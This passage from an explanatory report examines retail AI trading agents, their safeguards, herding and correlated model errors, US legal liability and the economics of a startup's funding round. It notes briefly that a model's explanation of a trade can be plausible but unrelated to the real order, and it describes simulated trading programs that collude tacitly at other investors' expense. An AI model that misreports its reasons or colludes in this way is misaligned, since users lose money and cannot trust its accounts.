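Like the earlier stop order at $95, the loss limit fails here because the price jumps past the chosen level overnight. It works better against a slow decline or a long run of small losses, which a daily cap on purchases would not stop.

Roberts says Robinhood limits how much the agent can trade "at a time", which would not by itself prevent this case. Users of any platform should check whether its limits also cover the day's total and the whole position. With leverage, it also matters whether a limit applies to the user's deposit or the full position, because at ten times leverage, 20 deposits of $500 support $100,000 of positions.

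A separate account is probably the simplest protection, because it works even if the user gets every other setting wrong. An agent that only buys shares or options outright can't lose more than the money in that account, but futures and other leveraged contracts can sometimes lose more than the deposit. A separate account also does little for privacy at Robinhood, where an agent can read the customer's other accounts.

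A stop switch should block new orders and cancel pending ones. It should work at the broker, because a faulty agent may not respond to a stop command. The user also needs to know what happens to existing positions. Selling everything might protect someone with a leveraged bet, but it would remove the farmer's hedge. Someone also has to be awake to press the switch. The 20 purchases in the example took 20 minutes, so automatic limits have to handle faults that happen before a person can react.

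The log is more useful for catching problems that develop slowly. It should show the request, the facts the agent used and when it got them, each proposed order, what the user accepted, and the price the order received. The agent's explanation can't replace this record, because a language model can write a plausible reason that had little to do with the order. A user who compares the log with the broker's statement once a week could find a duplicate order or an expired strategy before it becomes expensive.

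### How much human approval protects

Approval is optional at Robinhood, but Catalyst requires a human to approve, according to Garfinkle. How much this protects Catalyst's users depends on what they approve. If they approve a whole strategy once, they may catch a misread instruction, but they won't see a duplicate order or a change in conditions weeks later. In the $500 case, approving the rule once would have let all 20 trades through.

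Approving each trade would be safer but not foolproof, because all 20 requests would look the same and $500 would seem reasonable every time. The twentieth request would be much easier to reject if it showed that the agent had already bought $9,500 of the share that day. Checking two proposals every trading day, at 30 seconds each, would also take a user more than four hours a year, and the user probably wouldn't read the four-hundredth as carefully as the first.

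Experiments suggest that people give AI advice a lot of weight but don't simply obey it. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 400 South Korean employees to divide a hypothetical pension among 11 products, with a bonus that depended on performance. Each participant then saw one of two AI-generated portfolios and could revise their own. GPT-4 Turbo had produced a risky portfolio and GPT-4o a cautious one from the same product data.

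After seeing the advice, 81% of participants changed their portfolios. Of those, 95% moved towards the recommendation, typically by about half of the suggested change. About 37% of the difference between the two recommendations carried through to people's final choices. Participants who saw the risky portfolio therefore took more risk than those who saw the cautious one, purely because of a random draw. Which recommendation they saw had no detectable effect on their return relative to risk.

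This result is partly reassuring, since most people kept some of their original plan. But they had chosen a complete portfolio before they saw the advice, and they could move part of the way towards it. A trading agent's user may have an opinion about oil but no idea how much to invest, and an accept button may let them take only all of the suggestion or none of it. A product could preserve some of the participants' caution by asking the user to enter an amount before showing its suggestion, and by making the amount easy to change. The experiment dates from spring 2024, and people may trust today's models more or less than the ones tested.

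People also find it hard to judge the quality of the advice. In the laboratory study *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors? (2025)*, participants made better decisions with an AI adviser that personalised its advice than with one that didn't, but only when it had accurate information about their preferences. Even then, they could not tell the two advisers apart. An approval step is therefore good for catching a wrong ticker or amount, which the user can recognise, but much less likely to catch an unsuitable investment with a convincing explanation.

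There is still a good case for giving novices a clear proposal. *AI Financial Advice (2026)* found that about half of survey respondents used language models for financial advice, and that the advice broadly matched what economists recommend at different stages of life. A cheap explanation could help people who can't afford a human adviser, or whose adviser earns commission on what they buy. The Indian portfolio tool described earlier also helped investors who had held only one or two shares. If someone is about to buy a call option because of an online post, a screen showing that they could lose their whole stake may be the first useful information they have received.

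The content of the explanation matters, however. Choi and colleagues randomly added a short rationale to half of the recommendations and found no detectable change in how closely people followed them. The rationale explained why the portfolio made sense, but it left out the details a novice most needs and is least likely to ask for, namely the largest likely loss, the user's total exposure and the simplest alternative. The experiment therefore leaves open whether a summary of those details would work better.

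Professional traders are wary of unsupervised agents as well. St. Clair (2026), in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, reported in November that traders expected the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships to keep them in work for a while, though they have an obvious interest in that conclusion. Some of their bosses are more enthusiastic. *AI could shrink trader roles* quotes one who wondered about replacing ten traders with eight agents, an AI engineer and a risk manager. That plan still has two specialists looking after the agents, whereas a retail investor with one agent usually has nobody else to notice a fault.

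### When many agents make the same trade

Some dangers can't be seen from a single account. If 100,000 people each approve a sensible-looking $500 purchase of the same small company's shares at the same time, their agents send $50 million of orders. The early buyers push up the price, the later ones pay too much, and everyone may get a poor price if the agents all sell together. Per-trade limits, stop switches and careful approval would not reveal the problem, because no user can see the other users' orders.

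Members of Congress have told the SEC they worry that agents built on similar data could react alike and make markets less stable. Agents have already acted alike on a small scale in DX Research Group's memecoin game, where almost half of the active agents bought one token within an hour. Whether agents would do the same in a large market depends on why they act alike.

One possible cause is herding, or ignoring your own information to follow other traders. Hansen and Lee tested for it by repeating, with AI models, an experiment that other researchers had run with 32 finance professionals. Traders deal in an asset that starts at a price of 50 and turns out to be worth either 0 or 100. Each trader gets a private clue that is right 70% of the time and can see what earlier traders did. In one version, following the clue is always best. The models did so in 61% of decisions and the professionals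 in 46%.

In the other version, the price adjusts too slowly to earlier trades, so joining the crowd can be profitable. The models still followed their own clues 97% of the time, compared with 51% for the professionals. In one round, after four purchases and one sale had taken the price to 62, a model with a bad clue valued the asset at 30 and chose to sell. It avoided herding by overlooking the earlier purchases, which were evidence of good news. A correct calculation that included them gave a value of 83.

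When Hansen and Lee added guidance on how to make the most profitable decision, the models herded in 47% of decisions, which makes the study less comforting than its main result. The models' average expected payoff in this version of the game rose from 3.8 to about 15, so any company that competes on returns has a reason to give its agents similar guidance. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk (2026)* adds that herding increases the risk of extreme losses whether or not it is rational for each trader.

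The Federal Reserve experiment tests how a particular model responds to a clue and a crowd. It was not designed to test a real market, or a case where thousands of agents use the same model and read the same news. Those agents could all make the same trade without paying attention to one another.

Ross and colleagues studied that second cause. They gave seven models the same 64 market situations and measured the part of each model's trading that was not a response to the gap between price and true value. If *N* agents each have a variance of *σ*² in this part, and the average correlation between them is *ρ*, the variance of their average is:

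(1 − *ρ*)*σ*² ÷ *N* + *ρσ*²

Adding agents shrinks only the first term. For these models *σ*² was 0.021 and the second term was 0.010, so about half of the variance would remain however many agents took part. If their errors had been independent, the variance of the average of 1,000 agents would have been about 0.00002, nearly 500 times smaller than 0.010.

More capable models had more strongly correlated errors. The correlation did not differ significantly between models from the same company and models from different companies, but seven models are too few to rule out a difference. Letting customers choose between OpenAI and Anthropic, as Robinhood does, may therefore spread the risk less than it appears to.

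Acting alike is not always harmful. In the simulated market, more language-model traders brought prices closer to the true value when their information was accurate. When they were the only traders and received the false commentary, pricing errors were five to seven times the baseline. Real markets also include professionals who would buy an obviously underpriced share, so errors should normally be smaller and shorter-lived. That protection is weakest in small tokens and obscure event contracts, where few professionals trade.

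Collusion is a different problem, because it raises the profits of the traders who act alike. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates a few speculators who know an asset's true value, each a simple program that learns from the results of its own trades. If one trades heavily, the price moves quickly and the others earn less, but if they all trade cautiously, they share larger profits at other investors' expense. The programs settled on the cautious strategy without communicating.

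They did so in two ways. In markets with few random trades and fairly inefficient prices, an unusually large price move led all the programs to trade aggressively for a while. This cut everyone's profits, so no program gained by breaking ranks. In other markets, the programs tried aggressive trading, had bad luck and stopped, so they never learned that it could have paid better. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity".

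In Dou and colleagues' simulations, the programs earned more than they would have in competition, and prices became less accurate. The columnist Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that there can be no collusion without an agreement. That is a reasonable complaint about the word, but it doesn't change those results. A more important limitation is that all the programs used the same algorithm with identical settings. Dou and colleagues present their work as a proof of concept, so it shows that such behaviour is possible but not how common it is.

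The simulations are also a poor model of Catalyst's likely users, who rarely know an asset's true value before anyone else. An ordinary language model does not adjust itself after each trade, as the simulated programs did, unless its developer adds that kind of training. Retail investors are more likely to be on the losing side. The programs' extra profits came mainly from investors who paid little attention to new information or traded for reasons unrelated to the asset's value.

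Catalyst's agents start from users' theses, which could make their trades more varied than those of agents that choose for themselves. That variety would disappear if thousands of users took the same thesis from one viral post. Only Catalyst, or the broker that receives the orders, could see this. Catalyst could compare its users' combined orders in each asset with that asset's normal trading volume, then spread the orders over time or warn users before they accept a trade. It has not disclosed whether it does either.

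## Who is legally responsible for an agent's trades

In the US, the investor normally bears the loss when a fault gets past every check, unless a company involved in the trade broke a duty it owed the investor. The agent can't owe a duty because software is not a legal person. The duties fall on the companies that build the agent, offer it and carry out its orders, and each company's duties depend largely on its legal category.

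### What each kind of company owes the investor

According to the SEC's *Staff Statement Regarding Broker-Dealer Registration Of Certain User Interfaces* (2026), a broker is anyone in the business of carrying out securities trades for other people's accounts. Brokers must register, and nearly all that serve the public are also overseen by the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry's self-regulator. When a broker-dealer recommends a trade to a retail customer, it must reasonably believe that the trade is in the customer's best interest, after weighing the risks, costs and available alternatives. This duty doesn't apply when the customer picks the trade, but the broker must still seek a good price and keep accurate records.

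An investment adviser is a person or firm in the business of giving paid advice about securities. It owes clients a fiduciary duty, which means it must put their interests first throughout the relationship, not just when it suggests a trade. Automated advisers owe the same duty as human ones. Misra (2026) argues in *5 acute AI compliance risks advisors face* that regulators have been stressing this duty to firms that use AI, and that the remedy is often to have a person check the output.

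A software provider that is neither a broker nor an adviser has far fewer legal duties to its customers. It must keep its contractual promises and not deceive customers, and it is sometimes liable for negligence, though its terms of service usually limit how much it will pay. But whether a company falls into this category depends on what it does, regardless of what it calls itself.

Suppose a nurse has told the app that she needs her $10,000 in three months for a deposit on a house. She types, "I think chip makers will do well, and I want to make the most of it." The agent proposes spending all $10,000 on call options on a chip maker's shares. She accepts, and the options expire worthless.

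| Company responsible for the agent or the order | What it owed her | Her position after the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Broker-dealer whose agent recommended the options | A proposal in her best interest, given her savings and her deadline | Strong. She can take the firm to arbitration at FINRA |
| Broker-dealer that only carried out the order | A good price and accurate records | Weak, if the order went through correctly |
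| Investment adviser | Advice that fits her whole situation, and loyalty to her interests | Strong, though she would probably have to rely on state law or her contract, because federal law gives advisers' clients only a narrow right to sue |
| Software provider that is neither | What its contract and its marketing promised | Weak, unless it misled her or was really acting as a broker or adviser |

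Her acceptance does not excuse the broker-dealer or the adviser, since a customer accepts every recommendation that leads to a trade. The loss alone doesn't prove a breach. If she had $1 million in savings and wanted to risk 1% of it on chip makers, the same options might have been a reasonable proposal.

Who is responsible can depend on what went wrong. If the agent sends a correct order twice, responsibility depends on whose software repeated the order, not on the quality of the advice. A broker that runs the agent would have difficulty blaming the nurse. If she had connected an outside agent herself, the broker could say that it received two valid orders from her account.

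Much therefore depends on whether an agent's proposal counts as a recommendation. US regulators decide this case by case, but a message is more likely to count if it is tailored to one person's circumstances and encourages a particular trade. A user who tells the agent to "buy $200 of Ford stock" leaves it nothing to recommend. The nurse named only an industry, so the agent's choice of company, instrument and amount looks very much like a recommendation.

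### Which regulator covers which instrument

The best-interest rule and the investment adviser's duty apply to securities. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures and many other derivatives, has its own categories. A futures commission merchant takes customers' orders and holds their money, and an introducing broker finds customers or accepts their orders and passes them on. A commodity trading adviser gives paid advice about futures and similar contracts.

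| Instrument | Main federal regulator | Firm that takes the order | Firm that gives paid advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares and options on shares | SEC | Broker-dealer | Investment adviser |
| Crypto assets that are securities, such as tokenised shares | SEC | Broker-dealer | Investment adviser |
| Futures, including corn and regulated perpetual futures on bitcoin | CFTC | Futures commission merchant or introducing broker | Commodity trading adviser |
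| Event contracts | CFTC, though some states treat them as gambling | As for futures | As for futures |
| Other crypto assets, such as bitcoin itself | No full federal regulator, but the CFTC can pursue fraud | Varies, often under state licences | Varies |

If an agent recommended that the corn farmer sell four futures contracts, the SEC's best-interest rule would not protect her. A firm registered with the CFTC would have the lighter duty of learning something about her finances and warning her of the risks. When an agent moves between shares, futures and event contracts in one conversation, the user's legal protection could change without the user noticing.

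The last two rows of the table are the least settled. CFTC chairman Michael Selig defended his agency's claim to event contracts in testimony to Congress in April, according to PwC's *CFTC's Selig on the Hill* (2026). A bill called the CLARITY Act would divide crypto oversight between the two agencies. The law firm Orrick (2026) reported in August that Selig was preparing to use his existing powers if the bill kept stalling. One option would let crypto exchanges register with the CFTC and offer leveraged trading under its supervision.

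### The platforms' arguments

Robinhood says that hosting agents is not financial advice. According to Miczulski in *Is Agentic Trading Safe?*, it also treats the agents that customers connect as third-party tools that it doesn't control, supervise or audit. Robinhood says in its disclosures that customers assume all the risk of an agent's trades and of what happens to their data once it reaches the AI provider.

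This argument is fairly strong when customers choose and set up an agent somewhere else. People have long sent orders to brokers from their own software, and a broker that only receives an order hasn't recommended anything. The argument is weaker for the agents inside Robinhood's own app, where Robinhood selects the available models and supplies the tools. A customer who asks one of those agents for ideas could reasonably think the suggestion came from Robinhood.

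US securities law also voids any contract term that waives a firm's duties under that law. Customers can accept the risk that a share will fall, but they can't waive the best-interest rule where it applies.

Liquid, the company behind Co-Invest, says it doesn't have to register as a broker or exchange. Its founder, Franklyn Wang, told The Block that recent guidance from the SEC and the CFTC supports this view. The app doesn't hold customers' assets, and it trades only after the user taps a confirmation screen. Both facts help Liquid's case, but the guidance covers much less than what Co-Invest does.

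The SEC document is the staff statement of 13 April 2026. It concerns websites and apps that help people trade crypto securities from a self-custodial wallet, one whose keys only the user can access. The user decides what to trade, how much and at what price, and the software turns those choices into code for the blockchain. The SEC's staff will not object if the provider of such an interface operates without registering as a broker-dealer, provided it meets 12 conditions. Several would be hard for a trading agent:

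- The provider can't encourage users to make specific trades.
- The software can't describe a route for an order as having the "best price".
- It can prepare orders and show market data only by using objective rules that the provider has disclosed and outsiders can verify. A language model's judgement would be difficult to verify in this way.
- It can't exercise discretion over the trades or the market information beyond the functions in the statement.

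The statement also excludes any provider that gives investment advice, has access to users' funds, or takes or routes orders. The Block describes Co-Invest as routing orders to outside venues, though it may not be using the word in its legal sense. The exclusion for investment advice is a bigger difficulty, because Franklyn Wang said he would be satisfied if people asked whether to buy a memecoin and the app advised them not to.

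Even full compliance would give limited protection, because the statement expresses the staff's views, has no legal force and lapses after five years. In June, SIFMA (2026), the securities industry's trade body, asked the SEC to replace it with a formal rule.

The CFTC document is a no-action letter, in which a regulator's staff say they will not recommend enforcement against a company as long as it acts as it has described. Phantom, which makes a crypto wallet, wanted to let its users trade perpetual futures and event contracts through firms and exchanges registered with the CFTC. According to Cooley's *CFTC Issues No-Action Relief to Self-Custodial Crypto-Wallet Application* (2026), Phantom asked for the letter because it planned to steer users towards particular partners and share those partners' revenue, which earlier letters to software companies had not covered.

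The staff agreed on 17 March, on the understanding that Phantom would not hold assets, give buy or sell signals, or use discretion over orders. Phantom and each partner must also accept joint liability if Phantom breaks the commodities rules, so the partner is still liable if Phantom can't pay.

The letter doesn't protect Liquid. According to *What the CFTC’s New No-Action Relief Really Means for Self-Custody Crypto Wallets* (Valdez, Yatter and colleagues, 2026), the letter applies only to Phantom and doesn't address decentralised trading protocols, and other companies need to request their own letters. Even Phantom could not rely on the letter to send orders to the venues Liquid uses unless those venues are registered with the CFTC.

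Liquid has better support from a court ruling. In March 2024 a federal judge in New York dismissed the SEC's claim that Coinbase had acted as an unregistered broker through its wallet app. The judge found that Coinbase did not hold users' assets or decide where their orders went, and that comparing prices for them was not enough to make it a broker. Other courts don't have to follow that decision, and it concerned a wallet, not software that discusses what to buy.

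### The Foster–Sherman letter

On 23 June, less than a month after Robinhood opened its accounts to outside agents, a group of House Democrats led by Bill Foster and Brad Sherman wrote to the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins. The letter posted by the Office of Rep. Foster (2026) has seven names: Foster, Sherman, Stephen Lynch, Jim Himes, Sean Casten, Rashida Tlaib and Sylvia Garcia. The next day's press release, Office of Rep. Foster's *Foster, Sherman Seek Regulatory Clarity on Agentic AI Trading* (2026), adds Brittany Pettersen, which explains why Orrick's *Democratic lawmakers press SEC on broker-dealer and AI developer responsibilities* (2026) reports eight.

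The lawmakers' main complaint is that disclaimers leave it unclear who is responsible. Brokers say they don't supervise the agents, while the AI companies have "operated largely outside the securities regulatory framework". The letter has 13 questions, which fall into six groups:

- Questions 1, 2 and 9 concern what the SEC has already done. Did it consult the brokers and AI companies, approve any launch, or study whether particular models can comply with the law?
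- Questions 3 and 5 are about safeguards, such as limits on funding and order size, approval of trades, logs, and a process for customer disputes.
- Questions 4, 6, 7 and 8 concern responsibility. The lawmakers want to know when a developer must register, what it owes the investor, and whether a customer's use of an outside agent reduces the broker's duties.
- Question 10 is about the privacy of customers' financial data.
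- Questions 11 and 12 cover herding, invented facts and prompt injection.
- Question 13 asks whether the SEC has enough legal power or needs a new law.

Question 6 matters most to Robinhood's customers. If the answer is that an outside agent changes nothing, a broker would still owe every duty that doesn't depend on a recommendation, including supervision and protection of the account. But investors would have nobody to hold responsible for poor advice unless the answer to question 7 or 8 makes the agent's developer accountable.

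The lawmakers also urged the SEC to return to a 2023 proposal on conflicts of interest in software that predicts or guides investors' behaviour. The SEC withdrew that proposal in 2025, so its present leadership seems unlikely to revive it.

The signatories asked for written answers by 31 July. No reply was publicly known by early December, though the SEC may have answered privately. They belonged to the House minority and could not compel a response.

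### What the regulators have said

In a speech, *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*, Atkins argued that AI belongs to a long line of tools that includes the telegraph and the ticker tape, and doesn't need an entirely new set of rules. The SEC will not tell firms which models to use, because a rule written around today's technology would soon be out of date. He accepted that opaque models and widely shared errors could cause harm, but said "firms remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools that they deploy".

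Atkins bases his case for flexibility partly on the electronic trading systems of the 1990s. The SEC first dealt with them through individual no-action letters, then wrote a tailored rule once it understood them better. This is a sensible approach to a product that changes every few months. But the tailored rule let those systems register as broker-dealers instead of full exchanges, so someone was still accountable. It is also unclear who "deploys" an agent that runs on one company's model, uses a second company's tools and follows a customer's instructions. Atkins's principle works well for an agent that a broker builds and offers, but it does little to settle who is responsible when the customer brings one from outside.

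The SEC can enforce existing duties without a new rule. Over the coming year, its examiners plan to review advisers' fee-related conflicts, complex products, and brokers' compliance with the best-interest rule, according to *SEC's 2027 exam priorities put RIA conflicts and cyber risks in focus* (Almazora, 2026). All three could affect a company that sells trading agents.

Selig has been more specific about agents. At a CFTC forum on 28 October, he described a refrigerator that earns rewards on ETH holdings and spends them on groceries, according to EconoTimes' *CFTC Chair Selig Raises Accountability Questions for Crypto-Trading Agents* (2026). He used the example to ask whether the developer should register, who is responsible for what the software does, and how a regulator could identify the customer behind its trades. He also said agents could give smaller traders and businesses the kind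 of risk management institutions have, which is close to Iskandar's argument about the farmer. Selig promised a "grounded" approach and invited the industry's comments, according to Law360's *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance*, so his questions do not yet have official answers.

In December 2025, FINRA reminded brokers that their existing duties apply to generative AI and discussed agents for the first time, according to Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). It asked its members for feedback on agents the following month. In its next annual report, published on 7 December 2026, FINRA warns that agents can exceed their intended scope and build on their own errors. The safeguards it suggests include detailed logs, clear authority to shut an agent down, and no access to trading or payment systems, according to Almazora's *FINRA oversight report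 puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (2026).

A trading agent can't work without access to trading. FINRA's suggestion probably applies to the agents that brokers use for their own work, since the report describes practices for firms. It isn't a ban on customers' agents. Still, a broker that lets an agent place customers' orders should expect FINRA to ask how it controls the risk that this safeguard would remove.

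### Which duties Catalyst might have

Catalyst has not disclosed its registrations, but its legal duties will depend on what its software does, who holds the money and who pays for each trade. The table shows how US law would probably apply.

| If Catalyst... | For shares, share options and crypto securities | For futures and event contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends particular trades for pay | It is probably an investment adviser, or a broker-dealer with a best-interest duty | It is probably a commodity trading adviser, unless an exemption applies |
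| Decides what or when to trade after the user accepts a strategy | The case for treating it as an adviser is stronger, and the SEC staff statement doesn't cover it | It differs from Phantom, which has no discretion |
| Holds or can move users' assets | It normally needs to be a broker-dealer or use one, and the staff statement doesn't cover it | It normally needs a futures commission merchant to hold them |
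| Takes or routes orders | It may be a broker-dealer | It may be an introducing broker |
| Charges users a fee per trade | This points towards a broker-dealer, though SEC staff accept a fixed fee from a qualifying crypto interface | CFTC staff allowed this for Phantom |
| Takes payments from trading venues | The staff statement rules this out | CFTC staff allowed Phantom to share revenue, with disclosure and joint liability |

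The first row is the most important, given Robson's description. If Catalyst's agents choose instruments based on a user's thesis, they do more than pass on an order. Catalyst would have a better claim to be a software provider if its agents listed every available instrument by price and left the choice to the user, but the product would be much less useful.

An agent also needs some authority over the user's money to act "exactly when that event happens" while the user is asleep. A self-custodial wallet doesn't give it that authority. The user could sign an order in advance with a fixed price and amount, but if the agent chooses those details later, it has the discretion that both sets of staff excluded.

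The SEC has long treated per-trade fees as a "hallmark" of a broker-dealer because they give a company a reason to encourage trading, according to Fintech and Digital Assets' *SEC Staff Issues Statement on Broker-Dealer Registration for Cryptoasset Securities Interfaces* (2026). A flat subscription would reduce that conflict of interest, but a company that charges one for personal investment advice can still be an adviser.

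A registered partner could carry out the trades and hold the assets, which is a common arrangement. The partner would then owe users a broker's duties, but Catalyst could still be responsible for the advice. Users outside the US would have to check their own country's rules.

Anyone considering the product can search three free registers for the company's legal name, which should appear in its terms of service. FINRA's BrokerCheck covers broker-dealers, the SEC's Investment Adviser Public Disclosure site covers advisers, and the National Futures Association's BASIC covers firms registered with the CFTC. A missing entry could mean that a partner holds the registration, an exemption applies, or the company should have registered and didn't. Users should ask Catalyst which is true and get the answer in writing before depositing money.

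## How to judge the funding round as an investment

A company that makes trading agents can prosper while its users lose money, so an investor has to judge Catalyst differently than a user would. The investor needs to know the price of the shares, the fees Catalyst can collect and how long customers will keep paying them. Catalyst has disclosed none of these. Outsiders can still compare the round with others and estimate how large the company would have to become for its backers to earn a good return.

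### How unusual $30 million is

The round is about ten times the size of a typical US seed round. The second-quarter edition of PitchBook-NVCA's *Venture Monitor* (2026) reports a median of $3.0 million for the first half of 2026, down from $3.5 million in 2025. Catalyst's round falls between the medians for the next two stages, Series A ($19.4 million) and Series B ($40 million). Catalyst raised more than most seed-stage companies are worth. *At early stages of VC, rising round sizes and record-breaking valuations* (Dowd, 2026) reports a median value of $24 million, including the new money, among those that manage their share records on the platform Carta.

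Large seed rounds have become more common, though. Pipeline Road (2026), summarising Crunchbase data, counts about 360 US seed rounds of $10 million or more in 2025. They made up 9% of seed deals above $200,000, compared with 2% in 2018. Money for other startups has become scarcer. Seed funding on Carta fell by nearly half in the first half of 2026, to $3.8 billion, although deals recorded late will probably raise that figure (Neville, 2026, *The venture market shifted in the first half of the year*). AI companies took more than 60% of the venture capital that companies on Carta raised in the first quarter, according to Carta's *State of Private Markets* (2026).

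Liquid, the company behind Co-Invest, is the closest comparison to Catalyst. It raised an $18 million extension to its seed round in April, bringing its total funding to about $25.6 million, according to The Block. By late May it had a product on the market, roughly 40,000 users and more than $3 billion in trading volume since the previous August. Catalyst raised more than that total in one round, when all it had shown publicly was a pilot and a waitlist. Its investors may have seen better private results, or they may have competed harder to get in. One investor told Dowd that startup prices are "in many cases" irrational or hard to justify, even though he believes strongly in the companies.

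The investment may be modest for Sequoia. *Building Tomorrow's Transformational Companies* announced Sequoia's sixth dedicated seed fund in 2025, and press reports put the fund at $200 million. Sequoia hasn't disclosed how much of the $30 million it supplied or which fund the money came from. If it supplied half from the seed fund, Catalyst would account for 7.5% of that fund, and Sequoia could lose the full $15 million without serious damage.

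### What the investors must believe

Seed investors typically buy 19% to 20% of a company, according to Dowd. If investors bought 20% of Catalyst in this round, the company was worth $150 million including the new money. That would be a very high price, since Sierra Ventures' *Inception Investing in 2026 According to Data* reports that only the top 5% of seed-stage companies are worth $80 million or more. At a value of $80 million, the investors would have had to take 37.5% of Catalyst, which would leave unusually little for the founders and staff.

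Later funding rounds create new shares and shrink the early investors' stake. If they halve it, the value the company must reach is:

value needed = return sought × value after this round ÷ 0.5

For a tenfold return on a $150 million valuation, that is 10 × $150 million ÷ 0.5, or $3 billion. The answer depends heavily on the undisclosed price:

| Share bought for $30 million | Company's value after the round | Value needed for a tenfold return |
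|---|---|---|
| 10% | $300 million | $6 billion |
| 20% | $150 million | $3 billion |
| 30% | $100 million | $2 billion |

Seed investors need large returns from their successes because most seed investments return little or nothing. An investor who gives Catalyst a one-in-ten chance of success, and expects nothing back otherwise, needs a tenfold return from success just to break even on average. To average 10% a year over eight years, success would have to pay about 21 times the investment, which means a company worth $6.4 billion. Sequoia and the others can therefore think Catalyst will probably fail and still consider the round a good bet. An individual who buys shares in one or two startups can't rely on the same reasoning, because an investor needs a large portfolio to have a good chance of holding one of the rare winners.

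The pilot's trading volume would support only a small business. If "hundreds of millions" over a couple of weeks means $300 million every two weeks, and Catalyst keeps 0.05% of it, the company would earn $3.9 million of revenue a year on $7.8 billion of volume. A $150 million valuation would then be about 38 times revenue. If buyers would eventually pay ten times revenue for the company, it would need $300 million of revenue a year to be worth $3 billion. At the same fee, that would take $600 billion of trading a year, 77 times the pilot's pace.

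A higher fee would make the target easier to reach. Robinhood earned $120 million from $50 billion of crypto trading in the third quarter of 2026, or about 0.24%, according to EconoTimes' *Robinhood Sets Revenue Record as Third-Quarter Profit Falls 14%* (2026). At that rate, trading at the pilot's pace would bring in about $19 million a year, and $300 million of revenue would require $125 billion of volume.

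But traders may not sustain a fortnight's volume for a year. In the invented pilot above, 100 traders with $2 million between them produced $280 million of volume in two weeks. A fee of 0.05% would cost them $140,000, or 7% of their money. At the same pace, a year's fees would come to 1.8 times the money they started with, so they would need large profits or regular new deposits to continue. An investor should therefore ask Catalyst how many of each month's new users are still trading six months later, and how much of their money remains.

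Other small companies have produced similar volume. According to its own description in Y Combinator's startup directory (2026), Arbital has three employees and handles $435 million of trades a month. Catalyst's $300 million every two weeks is about $650 million a month. In the same directory, Axiom, which offers memecoins and perpetual futures, reports $10 million of monthly recurring revenue and $5 million of monthly profit. If those figures are right, a small company can earn a great deal from active crypto traders, which is encouraging for Catalyst's backers. The figures are little evidence of whether it can earn as much from the everyday investors Catalyst eventually wants to serve.

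### What each way of charging rewards

Catalyst could charge for each trade, for access to the product or for the money it looks after. The table uses assumed rates to show how much business Catalyst would need under each method.

| Way of charging | Assumed rate | Needed for $3.9 million a year | Needed for $300 million a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| By volume | 0.05% of each purchase or sale | $7.8 billion traded | $600 billion traded |
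| By subscription | $20 a month | 16,250 subscribers | 1.25 million subscribers |
| By assets | 0.25% a year | $1.56 billion held | $120 billion held |

**Charging by volume** would earn Catalyst more from customers who trade often, take large positions and use leverage. To hedge, the corn farmer sells about $90,000 of futures and later buys them back, so a 0.05% fee would bring in roughly $90 a year. Each of the 100 traders in the invented pilot would bring in $1,400 every two weeks, or $36,400 a year at that pace, about as much as 400 farmers. With that incentive, the company would find it hard to put the farmer first, even if Iskandar sincerely wants to help her.

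**A subscription** brings in the same amount whether or not the user trades, so the company loses no fee when the agent recommends doing nothing. The company still has to persuade people to renew, and it may worry that users will see an agent that rarely trades as poor value. It also has a reason to limit heavy use, because each request to the AI model costs money. A price of $20 a month is realistic for this market, where Robinhood lists data subscriptions for its agents at $5 to $30 a month. The burden is heaviest for people with small accounts, since $240 a year is 12% of a $2,000 account but 0.24% of a $100,000 one.

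**A fee on assets** rewards the company for attracting money, keeping it and helping it grow. This fits the aim Zheng described to Garfinkle, to "safeguard your cash", better than the other two do. But it could make the company reluctant to tell a customer to withdraw money to pay off a credit card. At 0.25%, a $2,000 account brings in $5 a year, which might not cover the cost of running its agent, so the company would be under pressure to find wealthier customers.

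Companies can combine these methods. A flat subscription removes the incentive to encourage trading, but only if the company doesn't also collect money from the firms that receive its users' orders.

### Payment for order flow

Many US brokers can offer trades without commission because trading firms called wholesalers pay them for customers' orders, a practice known as payment for order flow. Suppose investors can buy a share on the public exchanges for $50.02 or sell it for $49.98. A customer orders 100 shares, and the broker sends the order to a wholesaler, which fills it at $50.01. The customer pays $1 less than on the exchange. If the wholesaler can then buy the shares for $50.00 each, it makes $1 and might pay the broker 20 cents of that.

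The best argument for the practice is that the customer, broker and wholesaler can all do better than they would if the trade took place on the exchange. But the broker has a conflict of interest, because it could have asked for a better price for the customer instead of the 20 cents. It also earns another 20 cents whenever the customer places a similar order, so it benefits from frequent trading even though the customer sees no fee. Options usually have wider spreads than shares of large companies, which leaves more money for wholesalers and brokers to divide.

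Robinhood's results show how much a broker can earn from active trading. In the third quarter of 2026 it made $867 million from transactions, about 61% of its $1.424 billion in revenue, according to EconoTimes. That transaction revenue includes fees that customers pay directly and payments from trading firms.

| Product | Transaction revenue | Share of the $867 million |
|---|---|---|
| Options | $399 million | 46% |
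| Event contracts | $173 million | 20% |
| Shares | $121 million | 14% |
| Crypto | $120 million | 14% |
| Other | $54 million | 6% |

Options earned more than three times as much as shares. Revenue from event contracts was more than six times its level a year earlier, so a new kind of instrument can become a large business quickly. Investors in Catalyst may hope for similar growth. Crypto revenue fell 55% over the same year, which is a reason not to value a trading company on its best quarter.

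At the third quarter's pace, Robinhood's annual transaction revenue is about 0.9% of the $396 billion on its platform, roughly three and a half times what a 0.25% annual fee would bring in. A startup that needs to justify a high valuation will therefore be tempted to build its business on active trading, even if its founders would prefer to run a savings business.

US brokers must publish quarterly reports on where they send customers' orders and what they receive in return. Once Catalyst names the broker that handles its users' trades, anyone can read that broker's report. The report may not cover crypto or event contracts, though, and it wouldn't reveal a separate payment from the broker to Catalyst.

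### The competition

Several companies launched trading agents or ways to connect them in the six months or so before Catalyst's round became public. Most of the dates below come from Miczulski, and those for Gemini and Liquid come from The Block.

| Company | Product | Launch in 2026 | How it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Agents | From 31 March | The customer approves an agent before it starts |
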